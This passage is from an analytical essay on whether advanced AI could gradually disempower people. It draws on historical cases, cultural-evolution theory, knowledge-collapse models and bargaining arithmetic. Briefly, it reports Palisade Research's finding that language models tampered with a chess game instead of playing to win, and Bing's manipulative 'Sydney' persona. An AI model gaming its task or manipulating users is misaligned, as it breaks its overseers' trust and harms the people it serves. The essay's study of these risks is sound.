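But Japan started with over 30 million people, a functioning state, busy commercial cities and schools that perhaps 40% of boys attended. These advantages made it easier to copy the West and harder for the West to conquer Japan. Western powers also wanted trade and harbours from Japan more than land to settle. Egypt and China bought foreign weapons and built factories in the same century with much less success, so deciding to copy was not enough. Despite its own experience with stronger powers, Japan treated weaker peoples harshly. The Meiji government settled Hokkaido with Japanese farmers at the expense of the Ainu, and it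 annexed Korea in 1910.

The Cherokee, in the south-eastern United States, quickly copied American institutions but still lost their land. By 1828 they had their own writing system, a newspaper, a written constitution and many prosperous farms, some of which used enslaved workers. They took their case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in their favour in 1832. But white settlers wanted the land for cotton, and prospectors had found gold on it. In 1838 the army forced most of the remaining Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died. The Cherokee numbered perhaps 16,000, compared with Japan's 30 million. Copying did not make their land less attractive to settlers, and may have made it more attractive, because settlers could take over farms that were already cleared.

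### People who lose ground in their own society

Meiji Japan kept its independence by ending its reliance on a separate warrior class, the samurai, who lost their privileged position. In 1876 the government ended their hereditary stipends and their right to wear swords. Some samurai rebelled the next year, and a largely conscript army defeated them. Most of the men who made these reforms were samurai themselves, and many other samurai found work as officials, officers or teachers.

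Duvenaud's example of such a shift is the English landed aristocracy. In the early nineteenth century, landowners dominated both houses of Parliament and made up most of the country's richest people. Others then made fortunes in cotton, shipping and banking. In 1846 Parliament, still full of landowners, ended the tariffs that protected their grain. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in cheap American wheat, and the fall in wheat prices, by roughly half in 25 years, cut farm rents. More and more men gained the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto budgets.

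The aristocrats' position weakened mainly because the rest of the economy grew, not because anyone confiscated their estates. Suppose a class receives 10% of national income. If its income stays the same while the economy grows by 2% a year, its share falls to about 1.4% in a century, even though it is no poorer. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment.

The British aristocracy declined comfortably. Aristocrats could buy railway shares, marry into industrial families and use their seats in Parliament to slow changes they disliked. Those who owned land in London did very well, and a few of their descendants are still among the richest people in Britain. But their property was safe only because courts and governments kept protecting it. The Russian nobility also owned great estates while industry grew up around it, and lost them within months in the revolution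 of 1917. In England, inheritance taxes took a growing share of estates after people who owned no land gained the vote.

Ordinary citizens can end up worse off too, even in a state that wins its contests with others. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued that competition between states sometimes forces governments to treat their own people badly. If a new technology makes a harsh form of organisation more powerful than a gentle one, a government that prefers the gentle form must change or risk defeat. After enough contests, most of the surviving states are harsh, even if no ruler wanted this outcome.

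Soviet industrialisation is a plausible example of a society changing under pressure from stronger rivals. Stalin told factory managers in 1931 that the country had ten years to catch up with its rivals or they would crush it. The state seized grain from peasants to pay for machinery, and millions starved. Ten years later, the new factories supplied the army that fought off Germany. But competition can explain only part of what happened. Ideology and Stalin's desire to keep power also drove these policies, and it is far from clear that the famine made the country stronger.

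Competition can also improve people's lives, as in the account of liberal democracy that Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours. It can favor harsh governments in one century and liberal ones in the next, depending on what the technology of the time requires from people.

Liam Patell of GovAI, a research institute, challenged MacInnes's argument at the workshop, pointing out that if there are only two states, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. A standard game, which may differ from Patell's own model, shows how. Suppose that each year two governments choose whether to look after their people or to squeeze them to pay for arms. If both look after their people, each government scores 3. If both squeeze them, each scores 1. If only one squeezes, it scores 5 and the other 0.

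In a single year, squeezing is always the better choice. But suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and each government promises to squeeze for ever once the other has done so. A government values next year's score at a fraction d of this year's. Restraint is then worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and breaking the peace is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Restraint pays if

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. So two governments that care at least half as much about next year as about this one can both afford to treat their people well.

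This result depends on the victim being able to retaliate. If one year of squeezing gives a state enough of a lead to conquer its rival, it has no reason to fear later punishment and the equilibrium collapses. The equilibrium is also harder to sustain with many states, because two that hold back may lose out to a third that doesn't. There have been many states for most of history, which supports MacInnes's argument, but alliances and treaties show that groups of states can sometimes restrain themselves.

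### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out citizens of competing states because their fortunes varied widely from state to state. Several entries for prehistoric peoples are inferences from little evidence.

| Weaker side | What it could copy | Was it needed? | What it held that the stronger side wanted | How it fared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British foragers | Farming, but few seem to have done so | No sign of it | Good farmland | Left few descendants |
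| Danish foragers | Farming, and a few did | Perhaps for trade | Farmland | Left few descendants |
| Near Eastern foragers | Farming, over thousands of years | Not applicable | Little | Became farmers |
| Eastern Baltic foragers | Pottery, and much later farming | No sign of it | Little, as crops grew badly | Persisted, then merged with newcomers |
| Rhine–Meuse foragers | Some farming | Perhaps for trade and marriage | Little, as much of the land was wet | Persisted until about 2500 BC |
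| Neanderthals | Unknown | Unknown | Hunting grounds | Disappeared, leaving some ancestry |
| Tasmanians | Dogs and some guns | Only some women, by sealers | Grassland for sheep | Lost their land and most of their people |
| Cherokee | Writing, law and commercial farming | No | Land and gold | Lost their land but survived as a nation |
| Japan | Almost everything, in about 50 years | As a trading partner | Trade and harbours | Kept its independence |
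| English aristocracy | Investment in industry | Less and less | Political power | Stayed rich but lost dominance |

Several of these peoples met a more capable society without being displaced. Where displacement did happen, it took anywhere from a few decades to thousands of years. The stronger side's aims seem to have mattered at least as much as the difference in capability. The foragers who lasted longest lived on land that farmers couldn't easily use, while the Tasmanians and the Cherokee lived on land that settlers badly wanted.

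The cases provide less evidence on the main point Kulveit and colleagues make, that being needed protects people. Most of the peoples who lost their land weren't needed, as this theory would predict. But the Baltic foragers weren't needed either, as far as anyone can tell, and they survived because their neighbours left them alone. Sealers needed the Tasmanian women they abducted, but the women had almost no power because, like the farmers of the first states, they could rarely refuse to cooperate.

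Ten cases like these cannot support an estimate of how often weaker societies survive. Five of them concern the same event, the spread of farming in Europe and the Near East, so they are not independent. Japan and Tasmania are famous because they are extreme. Thousands of less dramatic meetings, in which neighbours traded, intermarried and slowly came to resemble each other, left no treaty or battlefield for historians to study. Hindsight also influences judgements about what a people "could copy". If Japan had become a colony, historians would probably now say that an isolated country of rice farmers and swordsmen could not have stayed independent.

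## What changes when machines take part in cultural evolution?

Meiji Japan could catch up with the West in about 50 years because it had Western engineers and teachers to learn from and Western factories to copy. Until recently, anyone who learned from outside their own group learned from other people. AI systems now produce ideas that people copy, teach people, and help determine which ideas spread.

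In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann, Henrich and colleagues (2023) sort the roles of machines in cultural evolution under variation, transmission and selection. A change in any of the three can transform a society. Between 1300 and 1600, Europeans adopted gunpowder from China (a new variant), began printing books (a new means of transmission) and regained an interest in classical ideals (a change in selection). Brinkmann and colleagues expect intelligent machines to change all three together.

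### New variants, and what happened to Go

Some machines produce variants by recombining what people have made. An early version of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, could draw an avocado-shaped armchair, but people had supplied both concepts and a person had asked for the combination. The board game Go is a better test of whether a machine can add something new, because every game has a winner.

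In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the world champion at Go, in four games out of five. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human play from a large database of games, and then improved by playing against itself. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone further from the edge than players traditionally did so early in a game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human making that move at 1 in 10,000. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It rediscovered strategies that people had found over centuries and then went beyond them.

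Professional Go players soon got better too. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research that used an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero to rate players' decisions since 1950. The ratings hardly rose until AlphaGo's win in 2016, then rose suddenly. Players copied some of AlphaGo's strategies, but they also started to make moves unlike both AlphaGo's and those of earlier human players.

The program might rate moves in AlphaGo's style too highly, but it plays better than any human, so its ratings are probably about right. The timing is good evidence that AlphaGo caused the change. The moves nobody had played before suggest that players built on what they had copied.

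Henrich's model of skill and population size can help explain the sudden improvement. Suppose that learners copy a machine with skill M instead of the best human player. Their average skill is then M − α + 0.577β, however poor the previous generation was. The best of N learners reaches

M − α + β(0.577 + ln N)

This is higher than M if N is above the critical number from the original model, e^(α/β − 0.577). A large enough community could therefore learn from a machine, overtake it and keep improving, as long as the machine stayed the same. But Go programs have kept improving, and their moves may be especially hard to learn from because they come without explanations.

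Go is probably an unusually favourable case. Its rules don't change, its best players study full time, and a bad idea soon loses games. In Baillie Gifford's *AI isn’t coming for your job. It’s coming for your mind* (2026), an investment manager similarly argues that the good outcomes on record mostly involve elite performers who get clear feedback, while ordinary users tend to hand the work over to AI.

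### Teaching and training

Chatbots learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pass on what they learn to anyone who asks. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this could make written knowledge easier to find and help people copy it more accurately, though it could also amplify the biases in that writing. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's account of innovation, more accurate copying would mean higher transmission fidelity. But transmission variance might fall, because millions of people would be learning from the same few chatbots.

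What a chatbot teaches also depends on the language of the question. Baillie Gifford's essay cites research in which AI gave more individualistic answers in English and more relationship-focused ones in Chinese. Someone from a less individualistic society who asks in English may pick up Western assumptions without noticing.

Much expertise is never written down. Junior lawyers, for example, learn judgement by doing tedious work that a senior lawyer corrects. If AI does that work, the firm saves money but the junior lawyers don't learn. Enrique Ide modelled this problem and found that automating entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth because novices no longer learn from experts. Each firm still has a reason to automate, since it gets the whole saving and can hope to hire experts other firms have trained.

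### Deciding what spreads

Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, had a large role in cultural selection before chatbots existed. Some suggest people to follow, date or work with, and so change who learns from whom. Others affect which books people read, by suggesting a book to one customer because another customer with similar tastes in films and music bought it.

In a village, neighbours copy the family whose grain stays dry, so a useful method tends to spread. A recommender system that maximises the time people spend on a site may spread whatever is hardest to stop watching. Chatbots go through a kind of selection too, because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this training could favour highly believable myths.

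*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that losing influence over culture is more dangerous than losing a job or a vote because people may not notice the loss. Culture shapes what people want, so a harmful change in culture can feel like a change of taste. The paper's main example is "Sydney", a moody and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Articles about Sydney were likely to end up in the training data of later models, and researchers could get other companies' models to behave the same way.

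Sahoo concludes that the AI training loop, rather than people, spread the Sydney persona. This doesn't fit the paper's own account, in which users deliberately provoked the persona and journalists wrote about it. Sydney is good evidence that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI model to another through human writing, but weak evidence that culture can already evolve without human interest. The larger claim is also hard to test, because if people can't notice what they have lost, their satisfaction isn't evidence for or against it. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence that would include the shares of popular works and distribution decisions that people make. This could at least show whether people's part in culture was shrinking.

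### Muthukrishna and Henrich on AI as a learner

In the interview *Is there a grand unified theory of everyone?* (Greenberg, 2024), Muthukrishna compares genes, culture and individual experience to control systems that respond with different delays. Too little or too much sun can cause illness decades later, which is too late for anyone to learn from experience, so natural selection adjusted skin colour to the local sunlight. If food and water move around constantly, animals do best by trial and error. Learning from others works best when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up, but slowly enough for the previous generation's knowledge to still be useful.

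Culture also supplies ways of thinking. Muthukrishna points out that people who count with stones have no obvious way to represent zero or a negative number. The number line, which became common only in the 17th and 18th centuries, makes both so easy that young children can learn them. He calls such ways of thinking "software" and thinks they explain more about human intelligence than the brain does.

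In his 2024 lecture, Muthukrishna described AI as a fourth line of information. According to Baillie Gifford's essay, he sees it as a system that searches everything humans have recorded and finds patterns that neither culture nor individuals would have found. This description fits a language model, though a language model could also count as a much faster way of searching the cultural line of information. The description doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to search. It learned by trial and error, as an animal might, but played far more games than anyone could in a lifetime. AI may therefore be better described as speeding up two old ways of learning, from culture and from trial and error, than as a single new one.

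Henrich considered whether AI could surpass people at cultural learning when he spoke to Patel in 2025. Patel argued that it could, because AIs can copy everything they know, communicate without words and grow in number almost without limit. On Henrich's own theory, a larger and better-connected population should know more. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he had several worries:

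- Many innovations begin as copying mistakes, and a perfect copy contains none.
- Chance meetings matter. In Silicon Valley, companies cite each other's patents more often if their employees go to the same coffee shops.
- Wars, pandemics and bad weather force people to try new things. A uniform system without such shocks might stagnate.
- An exact copy of a successful organisation may stop working a decade later, when everything around it has changed.

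Engineers could probably deal with most of these problems. They can add random errors or run many different versions of an AI, and Henrich himself suggested using many variants to solve the last problem. His point about institutions is harder to answer. He argues that the medieval Church transformed European society by breaking up large kinship groups into small families, and he doubts that an AI would have thought of doing this. Even if it had, along with a thousand other marriage rules, someone would still have had to find out which ones worked, and that could take generations of real people, however fast the AI was.

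### Is AI only a better library?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models, like writing, print or a library catalogue, are a way for people to use what other people have learned. They think much of this debate starts from the mistake of treating the models as agents that learn and act. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is getting help from millions of earlier letter writers and from the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.

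Farrell and colleagues compare large models to markets. A price condenses many facts about who makes and wants a product, so buyers can act on it without knowing those facts. A large model condenses human writing in a similar way, and loses a good deal of it. Real agents, in contrast, perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that machines might do this one day, but deny that making language models larger will lead to it.

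The comparison with markets is useful because it draws attention to who owns the models and who profits from them, since writers and distributors have conflicting interests. It also suggests that institutions can limit the harm, as libel law did for print and deposit insurance did for banks. Both points hold whether or not AI systems are agents.

However, this view is too narrow as an account of what AI can do. A library holds only what people have put into it, but some AI systems produce new mathematics. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learned by trial and error to multiply certain matrices (tables of numbers) faster than any method people had found. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used a similar approach to train a language model to make up mathematical statements and try to prove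 them, while separate software checked the proofs. People still chose the task, built the checking software and supplied the mathematics that the model started from. But human mathematicians also depend on earlier work, so this dependence is not enough to make an AI system comparable to a library.

AI systems can also choose how to pursue a goal that people give them. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Palisade Research (2025) told language models to win at chess against a very strong program, and some tried to tamper with the game instead of playing better moves. A library catalogue can't do anything like this. The study is evidence that the models have agency in choosing means. But because people had set the goal, it isn't evidence that the models can set new goals, as Farrell and colleagues expect a real agent to do.

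### Does AI make ideas more alike?

Language models tend to produce common words and ideas more often than rare ones. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that relying on them can therefore reduce the variety of a society's ideas and slow cumulative culture. Farrell and colleagues see the same danger, because models are least accurate about whatever was rare in their training data. But they suggest that having several models with different perspectives debate one another might reveal connections that no person had noticed.

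Experiments have found some loss of variety when people work with AI. Baillie Gifford's essay describes a meta-analysis that pooled 28 studies on creative work. People working with AI had better ideas on average than people working alone, but their ideas were much more alike. The MIT Media Lab researchers who recorded essay writers' brain activity also found that essays written with ChatGPT resembled one another.

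If people mainly copy the best idea, a society could be worse off with ideas that are better on average but more alike. Suppose 1,000 people each write a story, and story quality follows the same lopsided curve as skill in Henrich's model. With a spread of β = 1, the best story is ln 1,000, or 6.9 points, above the average. If AI raises the average by one point but halves the spread, the best story is only 1 + 3.5, or about 4.5 points, above the old average, so it is worse than before even though most stories are better.

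This example assumes that the stories become more uniform in quality, which doesn't follow from their having similar content. A thousand stories about dragons can still include a masterpiece. The experiments measure how similar ideas are within a particular task, usually over a short time, so they don't show that any society has become less inventive. In Go, by contrast, people played a wider range of moves after AlphaGo, possibly because it gave them ideas from outside human tradition, whereas a typical chatbot gives its users conventional ones.

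James Evans, a co-author of the paper by Farrell and colleagues, argues on the University of Chicago podcast Big Brains that science needs "cognitive aliens", meaning AI that thinks less like people. He says researchers are holding science back by training AI to think too much like us.

Variety may also depend on how many AI systems people use. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that pool people's beliefs. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes people learn less about at least one subject. The result is theoretical, but it is relevant to a world in which a few companies answer most people's questions.

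### How shared knowledge could collapse

A society might also stop adding to what it knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which AI advice helps each person who uses it but gradually destroys the knowledge they all share.

In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. The model then has four steps:

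1. Each person chooses how much effort, e, to put into learning. In the simplest version, the payoff is

   P(X) × P(Y) − eᵃ/a

Here X is the quality of society's general knowledge, Y is the quality of the person's knowledge of their own case, and P is the chance of getting each part right. The last term is the cost of effort, and a is a number greater than 1. Because the two chances are multiplied, a doctor who doesn't understand the disease gains little from knowing the patient's symptoms.

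2. Effort improves Y, but so does advice from AI. Each further improvement in Y helps less than the one before, so the better the advice, the less reason people have to learn for themselves.

3. Learning adds to general knowledge as a by-product. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own program, but if she posts the solution on the website Stack Overflow, other programmers can use it. One person's contribution is too small to affect her own payoff, so nobody takes this benefit into account when deciding how much to learn.

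4. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes. If K is what people contribute in a period and D is how fast the world changes, the next period's stock is

   X_next = 1/(D + 1/(X + K))

Suppose that D is 0.1 and the stock is 5. Contributions of 5 per period keep the stock constant. If AI reduces contributions to 2 and they stay there, the stock falls to about 3.6 and levels off. Knowledge collapses only if the fall itself makes people learn still less. This happens in the model because people have less reason to study their own case when general knowledge is poor.

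Whether this spiral continues depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards for learning. Let ε be the percentage by which they cut their effort when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. When the stock is small, the contributions needed to maintain it are proportional to X², while the contributions people make are proportional to X^(ε/2). The table starts each at 100.

| Stock of general knowledge | Contributions needed | Contributions made if ε = 2 | Contributions made if ε = 6 |
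| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 25 | 6.3 | 25 | 1.6 |

If ε is below 4, for example 2, people contribute more than enough to rebuild the stock of knowledge. If it is above 4, for example 6, they contribute too little, and the stock drifts towards zero.

Above that line, society has a tipping point. It can keep a large stock of knowledge if it starts with enough, but more accurate AI advice raises the amount it needs. Once the advice is accurate enough, knowledge collapses completely, whatever the starting stock. Below the line there is no tipping point, but more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, and almost perfect advice would leave very little of it. Moderately accurate AI can therefore make people better off in the long run, while very accurate AI makes them worse off.

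### How likely is a collapse?

The condition for a tipping point is hard to meet. If ε is 4 and the reward for learning falls by 10%, people cut their effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for depending so heavily on ε, which nobody has measured. Its value probably varies between fields. As Acemoglu and colleagues recognise, medical students can't cut their studies by a third and still qualify. Someone who programs as a hobby could easily cut back that much.

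*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also objects to Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. They relax it in one extension of their model, citing mathematical proof as a field where AI can check its own results. General knowledge then settles at a low level instead of zero. This extension is more realistic than the basic model for mathematics, where AI systems have already found new results. It is less clear that AI can replace what a doctor learns from an unusual patient. The model also doesn't distinguish general knowledge that people understand from knowledge they can only look up.

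Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins argues in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that including overlapping generations would change the model's main results on stability. The model leaves out people like the grandmother in Muthukrishna's example, who remembers the last drought. She would make the most difference if she taught her grandchildren whether or not she was rewarded for it. In the equations, even a small contribution that doesn't depend on rewards has the same effect as new knowledge from AI, and keeps knowledge from falling to zero. Compulsory schooling and curiosity could also provide such a contribution. So a total collapse is unlikely, but a large and lasting decline remains possible.

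Some knowledge-sharing has already declined. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge-sharing on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite research linking the site's decline to generative AI. They also report that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These findings support the claim that people contribute less in public when they can get answers in private, but they don't show that programmers know less. Many of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered, and losing those would do little harm.

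Acemoglu and colleagues propose making AI advice less accurate. If general knowledge has already fallen too low, the government would first suspend AI advice until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then allow it back with a permanent limit on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government requiring worse medical advice for today's patients to protect the knowledge of future doctors. Acemoglu and colleagues also count only average welfare over the very long run, so a suspension that lasted 50 years and caused many deaths would not count against the policy.

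Both papers support the less drastic remedy of sharing human knowledge better, for example through public forums and professional networks. In the model, this always makes people better off, because each person's effort helps more people and gives others more reason to learn. But the accuracy of AI that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of how widely it shares knowledge, so each further gain in tolerable accuracy requires a much larger increase in sharing.

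## Does the precedent support the forecast of disempowerment?

An obvious objection to the argument from precedent is that the gains from earlier transitions always went to people, even if they sometimes took thousands of years to arrive. Foraging, farming and industrial societies were all made up of people. When farming began, each person's share of the common knowledge fell, but the extra grain still fed human families.

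Kulveit and colleagues accept that new technology has usually made people better off overall, but they attribute this to society's need for people. If they are right, this record is much weaker evidence about what happens once people are no longer needed than about what happens while they are.

The objection also offers limited reassurance, because farming benefited humanity as a whole but not every group of people. British foragers got nothing from the harvests of the farmers who replaced them, and in the forecast about AI, all of humanity is in the foragers' position.

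### Will people still have work to do?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thinks people will remain necessary. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, he described AI as a "normal technology", an idea he developed with Sayash Kapoor. He means that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. He still considers AI important and compares it to the industrial revolution.

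Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could power machines anywhere in the building, so they could lay out the whole factory like an assembly line. Narayanan expects that offices will have to reorganise in a similar way before they get the full benefit of AI. People would then spend their time deciding what the machines should do and checking the results, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting.

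He supports this with examples of jobs that have survived automation. About ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would nearly disappear within five years, but there are now more of them. Machine translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers.

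Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these machines all did only part of a job, while AI may eventually do all of it. Their paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. This could happen because the human part of a job becomes more valuable as machines do the rest, until so little is left that too many people compete for it.

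Both sides should therefore expect plenty of work for radiologists at this stage, so we can't tell from employment figures which side is right. Bank tellers illustrate the risk of judging too early. Their numbers in the United States grew for decades after cash machines arrived, but fell once customers started banking on their phones.

Some economists argue more generally that people will always find work. Even if AI is better at everything, it can't do everything at once, so there should be some task worth leaving to people. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he accepts this in principle, but that the hassle of employing people could outweigh what they produce. Suppose a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $1. If supervising the person for that hour and correcting their mistakes costs $1.50, the employer does better with the machine even if the person works for nothing. Duvenaud compares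 this to hiring 12-year-olds, which most firms wouldn't want to do even at a dollar an hour.

Narayanan's timescale is compatible with the forecast, because disempowerment could also take decades. A slow change would give people more time to respond, which matters a great deal, but slowness alone wouldn't change the outcome. He also makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as self-improving AI.

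### When only one side needs the other

Specialists depend on each other, so none of them can safely ignore what the others want. People's dependence on AI could run one way.

A standard bargaining rule from economics can illustrate the difference, using invented numbers. Each side gets what it could make alone, plus half of whatever the two sides gain by working together. One side's share is

d + (T − d − e)/2

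where T is what the sides make together, d is what this side could make alone, and e is what the other side could make alone. Suppose that they make 100 together and 20 each alone. Working together gains them 60, so each side gets 20 + 30 = 50.

| Situation | First side alone | Second side alone | Second side gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each side needs the other | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| The second side can no longer manage alone | 20 | 2 | 41 |
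| The first side no longer needs the second | 95 | 20 | 20 |
| Both of these changes | 95 | 2 | 3.5 |

In the third row, the two sides would make more apart than together, so they separate and the second side keeps its 20. In the last row, they still gain 3 by cooperating, and the second side gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

If the second side can no longer manage alone, it loses only 9 while the first side still needs it. The surgeon who can't feed herself is in roughly this position. Once the first side no longer needs it, the second side loses 16.5 from the same lack of ability, which is most of what it had left. This is a better reason to worry about lost skills than any of the chatbot experiments provide. But these are the skills people need to support themselves, and almost everyone in a modern city already lacks them.

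People could also become richer while losing bargaining power. If AI raised the joint total to 2,000, and the first side could make 1,900 alone while the second could still make only 20, the second side would get 60. That is more than its original 50 but only 3% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

The rule leaves out force. It assumes that the weaker side can walk away with whatever it makes alone, which the farmers of the first states could not do. British foragers could feed themselves, but they needed land. Duvenaud expects people to face a similar problem eventually. He thinks machines could provide almost everything cheaply for a long and comfortable period. But if the machine economy keeps doubling in size, some basic resource such as land or power will become scarce. A family living on an acre might then look wasteful to everyone else, because the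 same acre could run millions of virtual minds. He points out that property taxes already push older people out of large houses to make room for younger families.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that the Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system, so AI systems would give up little by leaving people a share of it. Duvenaud asked who would make such a promise. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might decide to protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives at the edge always has a reason to take the next piece. The wetland foragers of the Rhine and Meuse were safe in a similar way until a group arrived that was willing and able to take over their land.

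### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such forecasts treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

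Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of market regulation and social security, which might soften the effects of job losses. China's Communist Party can control how quickly companies adopt AI and what people hear about it. The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. He thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely given such different starting points.

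His own term, "social singularity", refers to an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI. The change could come before the AI does, and could even prevent the AI from being developed. So a forecast of disempowerment might fail to come true if enough people believed it and acted in time.

The historical evidence is stronger for Jedlička's claim that people resist than for the hope that they succeed. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Later workers did much better by striking, but a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when studios still needed writers. If studios could make popular films without them, the same strike would achieve little. So resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm is still small and fewer people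 see a reason to resist.

Competition between countries also makes resistance harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that give up the economic benefits of AI to become weaker than those that don't. Citizens might then have the least power in the countries with the strongest economies. This is a serious problem, but a country that falls behind isn't always conquered. A country with nuclear weapons, for example, could probably keep its own institutions even if it fell far behind its rivals.

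Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that AI systems might give people good advice about avoiding disempowerment, but he doubts that advice would be enough. Many Europeans could see the First World War coming, and their efforts to prevent it contributed to it. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AI that would help them organise against the government. He says that people still have influence for now but are bad at coordinating. AI may later make it much easier to negotiate and enforce agreements, but by then people may have too little influence to shape them.

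Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for years before a sudden revolt, and that a government that put down the revolt might end up stronger. He doesn't claim that resistance will save anyone from disempowerment. His criticism is mainly a reason to be less confident in any one path, including the gradual one.

### Evolution is too slow to be the route

If human brains shrank because people shared knowledge, AI might shrink them further. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggests this in Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*. He compares people and AI to two species that help each other. AI could do more of our remembering, and people with smaller brains would have the advantage of safer births. Their descendants could still do remarkable things, "as long as they can access the AI".

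Brooks also describes an outcome in which AI becomes more like a parasite. Social media began as a useful way to keep in touch and now leaves many users too little time for sleep and friends. If AI captures even more attention, it could affect who has children, and people might evolve to be better at ignoring it. He draws on the history of dogs, in which people unintentionally bred tamer animals by driving away or killing the more aggressive wolves that came near them.

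He stresses that all this involves a lot of speculation. He expects the genetic effects to be small compared with AI's immediate effects on people's lives and culture, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*, which covers his research paper.

The arithmetic supports him. The estimate for the past was that brains could shrink by one standard deviation, about a tenth of their size, in 3,000 years if the smaller-brained half of the population had 5% more surviving children. For the same change to happen in 300 years, selection would have to be ten times as strong, so the smaller-brained half would need nearly 60% more surviving children in every generation. Nothing about AI seems likely to produce such a difference. Caesarean sections and plentiful food have also made large heads less of a disadvantage.

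*Pan-Evo*, a review of how information evolves, suggests that the change could take thousands of generations, because genetic variants for small brains are usually rare and recessive, meaning that a variant has an effect only in someone who inherits it from both parents. This estimate is probably too slow, since brain size already varies a good deal and many genes affect it. But even 11 generations is far longer than the roughly four years that chatbots have been in wide use.

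AI could take over most human work long before it noticeably affected the size of people's brains. Shrinking brains therefore can't be the route to disempowerment, and the forecast is no weaker if the evidence from old skulls turns out to be misleading.

People and AI could also evolve as a single unit. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that this would require children to inherit their parents' AI, which parents could arrange by copying the algorithms from their devices to their children's. An AI that helped its family raise more children would then spread along with them. Such an AI would depend on people as much as they depended on it, so Rainey's idea is almost the reverse of disempowerment. However, today's AI companies don't pass on their models through families. They can copy a popular model to millions of customers, whether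 or not those customers have children.

### AI systems have owners

Nobody owned the farmers who spread across Europe. They had their own aims, and the foragers they met had no legal claim on their harvests. AI systems, by contrast, belong to the companies that build them, which can in principle switch them off. If AI does all the work, the income should go to its owners, who are people, which would make AI an extremely productive asset rather than a rival group.

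Duvenaud agrees that ownership could protect people, and he supports efforts to help them keep a share of the wealth. But he thinks the protection is fragile. English landowners, for example, largely missed out on the new fortunes of the industrial revolution. In January 2026 he noted that ordinary people couldn't buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, although nobody had set out to exclude them.

The fact that AI has owners is not much help to people who own no shares in it. They would depend on the owners' generosity or on taxes. Today most people can recover from losing their savings because they can still work. Duvenaud points out that without paid work, someone who lost their capital might never get it back.

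For the owners themselves, the difference between AI and a rival people would stop mattering in any of these circumstances:

- *The owners can't use their control.* British monarchs kept their crown and many of their formal powers while others came to make the decisions. The owner of a company that AI runs might likewise have the right to overrule it, but no way of knowing when to, and might risk ruin by trying.
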